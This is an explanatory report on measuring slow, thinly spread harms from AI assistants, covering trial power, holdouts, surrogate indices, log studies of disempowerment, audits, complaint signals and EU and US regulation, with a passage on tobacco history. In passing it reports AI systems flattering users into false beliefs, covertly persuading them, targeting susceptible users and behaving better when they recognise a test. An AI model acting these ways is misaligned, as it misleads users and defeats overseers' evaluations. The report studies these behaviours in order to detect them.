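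A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. With two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations,

people needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

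| Effect | People per group | With good earlier measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one overt conversation about a basic income) | 120 | 24 |
| 0.20 SD (lower social satisfaction after a sycophantic AI) | 390 | 80 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert argument) | 13,600 | 2,700 |

The last column shows how much researchers gain by measuring people before the trial starts. Much of the noise in a trial comes from lasting differences between people. For example, someone who liked the idea of a basic income in July will probably still like it in September. If earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, the number needed falls to 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d². The table uses an R² of 0.8.

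Velez and colleagues came close to that. Their final survey reached about 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the others, so a simple comparison would have had a standard error of √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or about 0.040 SD. They adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's views and a few other characteristics, which brought the standard error down to 0.018 SD. A simple comparison would have needed about five times as many people to match that precision. Even so, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD with its registered one-sided test.

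Earlier measurements help much less when the harm is an event, such as the end of a friendship. Suppose 2% of people lose a close friend to a quarrel each year, and an assistant raises this to 2.2%. A trial would need about 81,000 people per group to detect the difference, and a survey beforehand would be little help in predicting who was about to quarrel.

### Long-lived holdout groups

A company can find that many people without recruiting anyone. It keeps a small random share of its users, called the holdout group, on an older or unmodified version of the product while everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the groups a year later measures the change's long-run effect on people who were using the product when the test began. At a company with a billion users, a 0.1% holdout would contain a million people.

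*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects what experimenters from 15 online platforms have learned about long-run effects. Platforms typically test a change for between three days and three months, although at least seven also run some longer tests of single features. A few of the long tests reversed the early result. Facebook, for example, turned off some of its quality signals, including those that demote clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users without the change.

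Most of the experimenters thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, two-week and two-month results would have led the company to the same decision 95% of the time. This is only partly reassuring about AI assistants, because two months is still short and the tests mostly measured activity or revenue, which can rise while users' lives get worse. Platforms also stop tests with obviously bad results early, so few of those appear in the long-run record. The experimenters named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and making an assistant more flattering seems closer to that kind of change, such as promoting clickbait, than to moving a button.

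Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old version, and some users miss out on improvements. They also become harder to interpret as the product changes. If a company updates its model six times in a year, the holdout measures the combined effect of all six updates, and the benefits of five could mask the harm from one. Freezing both versions would solve this, but the company would then be studying a product it no longer sold. The trial by Velez and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because they added economics content for every group midway through. The comparison remained fair, but the result applies to a service that steered people towards economics.

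Spillover is harder to fix. Suppose an assistant lowers each user's wellbeing by 0.10 SD directly, and living among other users lowers everyone's by a further 0.04 SD. The holdout group suffers the second loss too, so the experiment measures only the direct loss of 0.10 SD. The only remedy is to withhold the assistant from whole schools, firms or towns.

### Encouragement and the exposure correction

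Outside researchers can rarely hold back a product, and they cannot make people use a companion app for a year. In an encouragement design they randomise an incentive instead, such as a free subscription, and some people change their behaviour because of it. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not gives the intent-to-treat effect. The researchers can then correct for incomplete exposure:

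effect of exposure = intent-to-treat effect / difference in exposure

The same correction works for any trial in which assignment changes exposure for only some people. In the covert persuasion trial, dividing the 0.034 SD effect by the 51-percentage-point difference in exposure gives 0.067 SD (0.068 using unrounded figures). This is the average effect on people who heard the argument only because of their assignment, not on those who never heard it or would have heard it anyway.

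The correction assumes that assignment never makes anyone less exposed, and that it affects people only through the exposure the researchers counted. The second assumption may not hold exactly here, because a chatbot told to be a "proponent" of a basic income might also slant its answers about taxes without naming the policy. If 0.010 of the 0.034 came from such answers, the effect of the counted conversations would be 0.024/0.51, or 0.047 SD.

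Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure also adds no power, because the standard error grows in proportion (from 0.018 to 0.035 here). An experiment with weak encouragement therefore needs very large samples. If a free subscription raised use of a companion app by 20 percentage points, and use lowered wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the intent-to-treat effect would be 0.01 SD. Detecting it would take 157,000 people per group, or about 31,000 with good earlier measurements. A larger incentive would persuade more people to use the app, but the added users would increasingly have little interest in it, like the Replika participants who mostly stopped when the payments ended.

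### Paying people to stop

Once most people use a product, it is easier to pay some of them to give it up. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups had to leave for a while, so everyone believed the study was about leaving. This made it less likely that one group would drop out or try to please the researchers more than the other.

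Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the 61 outcomes tested. Some people logged back in, so these figures are scaled up to estimate the effect of staying off completely. The payments eliminated 87% of normal Facebook use and 89% of normal Instagram use, which implies differences of about 0.052 and 0.037 SD between the groups as assigned.

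Slight differences in dropout between groups can distort estimates of effects this small. People in the groups paid to stay away longer were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. If those extra 2% were each half a standard deviation happier than the rest, they would raise their group's average by about 0.01 SD, a sixth of the Facebook effect. Allcott and colleagues lost only 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample, but a two-year trial would probably lose many more.

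The design measures the effect of replacing one platform with whatever people do instead. Phone records from some participants showed that other apps took up about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram. Someone paid to give up ChatGPT could likewise switch to Gemini, and the trial would then compare two chatbots. The sample was also unusual, since Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main analysis.

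Deactivation trials can also miss slow harm, because they measure what improves when people stop using a product, which may not be what deteriorated while they used it. A friendship lost over two years of confiding in a chatbot would not return within six weeks, so a trial could find no effect even if the harm were large and permanent.

Still, these trials are much better than comparing users with non-users. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were wrong in directions they could not have predicted.

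### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a product in one place before another, which lets researchers compare whole communities. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's spread from Harvard in February 2004 to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. They dated its arrival at 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and combined those dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey.

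Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. If scores for poor mental health rise by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) at colleges that have just got Facebook and by 0.04 SD at colleges that don't have it yet, the estimated effect is 0.08 SD. The subtraction removes lasting differences between colleges and anything that affects all students equally, such as a recession. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

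This estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that students' mental health would have changed in the same way at both sets of colleges without Facebook. More selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health. A stable gap would not bias the result, but a gap that was already widening would. The researchers therefore looked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived, and also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time. These checks cannot rule out the possibility that something else affecting mental health happened to change at the same time as Facebook's arrival.

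The main advantage of this design is that it captures spillover. By September 2005 there were 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates at the first 100 colleges, so students who never joined still lived among people who had. The 0.085 SD estimate includes the effect on them, whereas paying scattered individuals to leave does not change what their friends do. This might help explain why the estimate is larger than the one from the deactivation trial, but the two studies also covered different people, questions and versions of Facebook, which had no news feed in 2004.

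Rollouts also let researchers track effects for longer than most trials do. The college data covered up to two and a half years of exposure, and the effect seemed to grow over that time. But by the end of 2005 nearly every college had Facebook, so almost no unexposed group remained, and from then on researchers can compare only early adopters with late adopters. If the harm is still growing among the early adopters, using them as the baseline makes the effect on the late adopters look too small.

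ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, which ruled out a similar study of its launch. Individual features still roll out in stages, as ChatGPT's advertising did across 89 countries. A study of that rollout would provide less information than its number of respondents suggests, because people in the same country share the same news and economy. If it surveyed 1,000 people in each of the 89 countries, and national events accounted for 1% of the variation in their answers, the 89,000 respondents would provide only about as much information as 8,100 independent ones.

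### Bans and outages

Governments sometimes create natural experiments by suddenly removing a product, which changes who is exposed to it for reasons outside the researchers' control. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in total. They report that the Italян developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

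The evidence for that headline is weak. The 50% refers to releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for download. Only 2.4% of the developers published one on a typical day, so the drop was 1.2 percentage points. It occurred among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, but broader measures of their activity did not change significantly. No measure changed significantly for developers without an affiliation.

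The recovery may also have happened either because developers managed without ChatGPT or because they regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in the use of Tor and in searches for virtual private networks, both of which can get around a national block. If 40% of users evaded the ban, the measured effect would be only 60% of the true one, and researchers can apply the exposure correction only if they know how many people evaded it. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, could not identify these people and so analysed only the ban's first week. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, remained available, so studies of the ban measure the effect of losing ChatGPT rather than all AI tools.

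Bans are least informative about slow harm. They give the cleanest comparison in the first few days, before people find a way around the block, but habits and friendships hardly change in that time. A ban can show how much people have come to rely on a product. An outage could show this too, and a short one leaves little time for evasion. But outages usually affect all of a product's users at once, so researchers would have to compare those users with people who use something else, or compare the outage with the same hours on other days.

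### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company that updates its model every few months can't wait years for each result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to forecast long-run effects from early outcomes, which they call surrogates. It needs two sets of data. An experiment shows how the treatment changes the surrogates, and a second dataset, which needn't contain the treatment, shows how the surrogates predict the long-run outcome. In the simplest case,

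predicted long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + b₂ × (effect on surrogate 2) + …

where each b measures how strongly that surrogate predicts the long-run outcome when the others are held constant. The surrogate index is the long-run outcome predicted for each person from their surrogates and background.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results for Riverside and predicted them from what happened there in the first six quarters, using data from three other places to link early and late outcomes. The prediction was close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

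The forecast is valid under three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be as good as random in the experiment, once researchers adjust for people's background. The link between early and late outcomes must be the same in both datasets. And the treatment must affect the long-run outcome only through the surrogates, a condition called surrogacy. Researchers cannot check surrogacy from the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

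Suppose a company makes its assistant more agreeable, and users' satisfaction after one week rises by 0.20 SD. In the company's older records, people who were 1 SD more satisfied after a week had 0.30 SD higher wellbeing a year later, so an index based on those records predicts a gain of 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06 SD. But most of that correlation arose because people whose lives were going well were also easier to please. Satisfaction itself raises later wellbeing by only 0.10 SD for each SD. The agreeable assistant also makes users slower to repair quarrels, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.10 SD by the end of the year. The true effect is therefore 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.10, a loss of 0.08 SD, and a larger sample would make the company more confident in its prediction without correcting the error.

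Adding an early measure of contact with friends might correct the forecast, but only if the damage was already visible in the first week.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way averages can mislead, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose an update leads 900 loyal users to have two more sessions a week each, and 100 users who were thinking of leaving to have one fewer. Average use rises by 1.7 sessions a week, but more people leave, because the loyal users would have stayed anyway.

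Companies may reasonably tolerate such errors. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the Netflix study, concludes that the benefit of faster testing with the index probably outweighs the loss of reliability. A streaming service can make up for one poor decision with many good ones. That reasoning is weaker for effects on people's wellbeing, because the company may never measure them and so never correct them.

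The experimenters whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted also warned that a surrogate can stop working once a company targets it. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, sending everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-7 activity without doing much for day-60 activity. Training an assistant on early satisfaction carries the same risk. The experimenters preferred indices built from earlier long-run experiments to those built from records of ordinary use, but most platforms have run too few such experiments to build one. Even a handful would help to check an existing index. An index for the wellbeing of people who use AI assistants would need randomised trials that followed them for a year or more, and the trials described so far ended within about two months.

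## Monitoring conversations, complaints and populations

Until someone runs trials that last a year or more, developers and regulators have to look for slow harm in ordinary use. They can analyse conversation logs, test a product's outputs, collect complaints, and survey the public every year. None of these methods identifies a cause as reliably as a randomised trial, but they can cover far more people and continue for as long as the product exists.

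### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team defined disempowerment as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to avoid one of these, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

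A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
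|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms that a government plot is targeting the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user asks dozens of times whether they are a good person and trusts the assistant's verdict over their own | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in most areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower, compared with under 1% of those about software.

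Claude put users' beliefs at risk mostly by affirming what they already thought, and seldom by inventing falsehoods. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, the claims tended to escalate as the user built on each confirmation. These descriptions come from Claude's summaries of groups of similar conversations, which may exaggerate. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that such summaries emphasise the most worrying conversations in a group and can describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy".

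Sharma and colleagues also rated four amplifying factors, which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Strong attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating the AI as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Conversations with more of any factor generally had more potential to disempower the user. But the same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment potential from the same text, so part of the link may reflect how that model rates emotional conversations.

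Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018% of conversations, users had typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore find the messages users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

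Training on such ratings could reward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often they were disempowering. This is a better result than raw approval would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage disempowering replies.

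Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. However, people may stop rating routine work as models make fewer obvious mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that harm is growing.

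### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

A company might want to use a detector like this to warn users or alert staff, but because severe cases are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is accurate. Suppose it catches 90% of severe cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless conversations (its specificity). If 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe, 1.3 million conversations include 1,000 severe cases, and the detector catches 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 1,299,000, which adds 12,990 false alarms, so only about 6% of its 13,890 alarms are correct.

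| Conversations searched | Share that are cases | Specificity | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,300 | 99% | 6% |
| All | 1 in 1,300 | 99.9% | 41% |
| All | 1 in 1,300 | 99.99% | 87% |
| Relationships and lifestyle, moderate cases included | 8% | 99% | 89% |

With the detector in the first row, staff would have to read about 15 private conversations to find one real case. If the company sent automatic warnings instead, most would go to people who didn't need them. Searching only where problems are common works much better, as the last row shows, but it misses cases elsewhere, and many of the cases it finds are less serious.

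The system that Sharma and colleagues used flagged only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for beliefs, so it must have been more than 99% specific. But if it wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,600 harmless conversations, half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The researchers compared the system's ratings with one person's labels for 50 conversations, on seven scales each. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That sample is too small to detect such a rare error. To show with 95% confidence that the system wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, they would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no false alarms.

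In a separate test, the first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. Because there were errors in both directions, the true rate could be higher or lower than 1 in 1,300, and Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

Errors matter less for counting cases than for acting on them, because researchers can correct a count if they know the detector's error rates:

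true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The detector in the first row flags 1.068% of conversations, so the formula gives (0.01068 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.077%, which is correct. But if researchers assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.95% instead of the true 1%, they would get 0.13%. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the estimated rate of harm.

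A rate per conversation also does not show how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, someone with 300 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one. If the same few users have them repeatedly, far fewer people are affected, but each is affected more. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which pattern holds, because they analysed each conversation separately. For the same reason, if each chat were short and only mildly one-sided, their method would probably miss the user from the beginning of this report who keeps asking about a quarrel.

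### How daily users describe the same habits

Logs also leave out what people think the AI has done for them. Between April and July 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning an ability to shape their own lives.

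One of them, Angela, was juggling several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and said it had taken over the role of her best friend. She also credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. A detector might well have flagged her conversations for vulnerability, attachment and dependence, although she thought the chatbot had transformed her life.

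Angela cannot know how her life would have gone without the chatbot, and the detector cannot measure it. People close to a user may notice things the user does not, so the researchers also interviewed a friend or relative of four participants in each country. Participants with unstable lives used AI for the most sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Safeguards that restrict vulnerable people's use of AI could take it away from those who value it most, even though they may also be the people it is most likely to mislead.

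These users kept using chatbots after the chatbots made mistakes, so continued use is poor evidence that a product is safe. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including escaping a religious cult.

Many participants also had worries, and most were very sceptical about AI's effects on society. Travis, who used AI for data analysis at work, feared that he was "getting dumb" when he felt the urge to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the perceived gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Google funded the study, and the researchers deliberately recruited people who had already made AI part of their daily lives, which left out those who had tried it and given it up.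 The interviews show that heavy use can feel empowering, but not how often it does or whether the feeling is accurate.

### Testing the product from outside

An auditor can test an assistant by asking it the same questions every week, without reading anyone's conversations. This can catch a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Suppose an assistant wrongly takes the user's side in 10% of test cases and an update raises this to 15%. The auditor needs about 680 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could collect these replies in an afternoon.

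Slow drift is harder to detect. If each of ten updates added one percentage point, the same test would probably miss every step, even though together they would double the rate. Auditors therefore need to keep the replies from an early version and compare each new version's replies with them, as well as with those from the last release.

Identical questions also reveal little about how an assistant behaves once it knows a user. Li and colleagues propose tests that span several sessions and vary the order in which a user discloses things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether the user disagrees. A tester might describe a quarrel on Monday, ask about work on Wednesday and return to the quarrel a week later. The tester would then check whether the assistant had become more certain without new evidence, or had used an insecurity disclosed on Monday to influence its advice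 about work. Such tests have to use the product as released to the public, because memory and standing instructions can change how a model behaves.

Long tests with human testers are expensive, so researchers often have another model play the user. Simulated users can also represent unusual people, which is useful because a model can learn to treat susceptible users differently, as Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of users would trigger the bad behaviour, an audit with 50 randomly chosen characters has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 150 characters, the chance falls to 5%.

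A test with a simulated user can establish how the assistant behaved, for instance that it endorsed a one-sided account in all twenty sessions, but it can't establish how a person would be affected. As Li and colleagues put it, claims about human consequences need human evidence. If the model playing the user writes after the last session that it feels hopeless and has stopped seeing friends, those words depend on its training and instructions, and the tester could make the character more resilient by changing a sentence.

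Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which explain the bans in the EU AI Act, give this as an example of deceptive behaviour. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by basing prompts on real conversations that users have donated.

### Complaints, lawsuits and incident databases

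Drug regulators have long worked with reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Regulators therefore often compare reports with one another. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports about one drug that involve a particular problem with the share for other drugs. A consumer agency could compare complaints about chatbots in the same way. In this invented example, it receives complaints about a companion app and about all other chatbots.

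| | Withdrawal from friends | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

PRR = (30/600) / (100/10,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This app would easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, suggesting more than chance.

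Still, a PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the app's users are five times as likely to withdraw from their friends, because the agency doesn't know how many users each product has or what share of them complain. Suppose it had 10 complaints about withdrawal before a newspaper covered the problem, and 20 more people then complained. The ratio would have risen from 1.7 to 5 without any change in the app. If a billing error then led to 2,400 more complaints about the app, withdrawal would make up 1% of all complaints about it, and the ratio would fall to 1.

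Reports work best for harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear, because people then suspect the cause. Loneliness is common and has many causes, and someone who has slowly drifted away from friends may never think to blame an app. The users who kept approving of conversations that had misled them would not have complained either. Better forms would help a little. Li and colleagues suggest letting people describe a sequence of conversations rather than identify one offending sentence.

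Lawsuits provide fewer cases but much more detail. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what it knew and when. A complaint can also include conversations spanning many months, which log studies usually split up. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide quoted from months of his exchanges with ChatGPT. Such records can show how a pattern developed and suggest what to test. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a court decides what caused the harm. Lawyers also choose cases with serious injuries and clear evidence, so the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how common a harm is, and almost no evidence about harms too small to sue over.

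Incident databases collect reports of AI failures, often from the news. They are useful for checking whether a kind of failure has occurred, and whether it has also occurred elsewhere. Their totals rise with press interest as well as with harm. An entry usually requires a specific event, so a million people each becoming slightly less willing to apologise would not produce one.

### Following a population

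Panel surveys can detect harm that nobody complains about. The same people answer the same questions every year, which makes the survey sensitive to small changes. Suppose 20,000 people answer two yearly surveys about loneliness, and their answers correlate at 0.7 between the two years. The standard error of the average change is √(2 × (1 − 0.7)/20,000), or about 0.005 SD, so the survey could reliably detect a change of about 0.015 SD, which is less than half the effect of the covert persuasion about a basic income.

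Explaining the change is much harder, because rents, wars and new phones also affect people over the same period. Researchers can check whether people whose AI use rose became lonelier than people whose use stayed the same. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people, such as shyness, but not for events such as a break-up, which can make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot. A panel should also include people who don't use AI, because they may lose company when their friends use it.

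People often misjudge how much they use a product. If half the variation in reported hours is random error, a true loss of 0.10 SD in wellbeing for each extra daily hour will look like a loss of only 0.05 SD. Linking survey answers to usage records avoids this bias. It would also let researchers distinguish an hour of coding from an hour of marriage advice, a difference that matters more than total time if the risk is concentrated in personal conversations.

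Collecting chat histories intrudes on privacy, because they contain diagnoses, debts and affairs, and they describe friends and partners who never agreed to take part. People willing to share such records may also differ from those who refuse. As a compromise, software on the participant's own device could classify the conversations and send researchers only the totals, but researchers could not then check the classifications against the text. Li and colleagues argue that safety monitoring in general should collect as little data as possible and keep it for a limited time, because a detailed psychological profile is itself a risk.

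Privacy protection can also hide the people most at risk. Anthropic's research tool drops any group of conversations with too few users, and the company plans to raise the minimum substantially. A high minimum makes it harder to identify anyone, but it would also remove rare patterns of severe dependence from the results.

Panels also have to start early, because researchers can't go back and measure how lonely people were before they began using AI. Researchers can still add better questions about AI later.

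### What the law requires companies to look for

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

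Parts of the guidelines apply well to slow harm. The ban can cover unintended harm, so manipulative behaviour that a system learned from training on human feedback can violate it. The European Commission gives a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of psychological harm. Authorities also consider the number of people affected and the cumulative effects when they judge how serious the harm is.

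But under the guidelines, the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A million overpayments of 14 cents would probably not qualify, however large the total. Incidental manipulation also falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The ban does not directly require a company to monitor its users for years, but a company that never checked for harm would find it harder to show that its precautions were adequate.

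Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but the manipulation ban was already in force.

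The European Commission's AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should assess four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, and monitor their models after release. These provisions come closer to a duty to look for harm, but they concern severe risks to society more than a gradual rise in loneliness.

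California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide regular public figures, but a rise in referrals could reflect more distress, more users or better detection. The law does not require operators to measure dependence or the loss of friendships.

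In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that determines when a model needs extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and other policies. Both frameworks focus mainly on severe harms, so a mildly flattering assistant with a billion users could stay below any such threshold.

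### Who gives outsiders access

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental wellbeing. The detailed procedure for these requests has applied since 29 October 2025. A chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission has designated it or it is part of a designated service, however many people use it. Access can also be hard to enforce. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

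Companies can also voluntarily let outside researchers study their records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw only the totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block findings because they were unflattering.

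The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as legal or financial work, in more than half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, though, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. This is somewhat reassuring about who is in charge, but someone can direct a conversation about a quarrel and still come away with a more one-sided view of it.

The pilot also showed that poorly designed questions can produce misleading results. Researchers could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results with Claude's users, and Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably distorted them. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every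 conversation. Anthropic therefore advises against using the resulting groups to estimate how common a harm is.

A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed. That is encouraging for wider access, but the studies' design limits what outsiders can learn about slow harm. Each study drew a separate random sample from a short period, so nobody could follow one person from month to month. Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can expand the pilot, and it says it would have to reconsider its privacy safeguards before supporting research that follows users over time. It is also funding independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, with $5 million in grants.

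## Tobacco and leaded petrol: how slow physical harms were recognised

Researchers have identified slow, thinly spread harms before, without randomised trials or access to company records. Smoking and leaded petrol are two of the best documented cases. In both, someone gave a reasonable warning decades before governments acted, and the industry paid for much of the research in between. Because both warnings proved right, these cases show how a real harm can escape notice, but they can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are right.

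### Tobacco: a habit that killed decades later

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained most of the rise, but recorded deaths had risen just as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Air pollution and cigarette smoking had both increased, so either could have been the cause.

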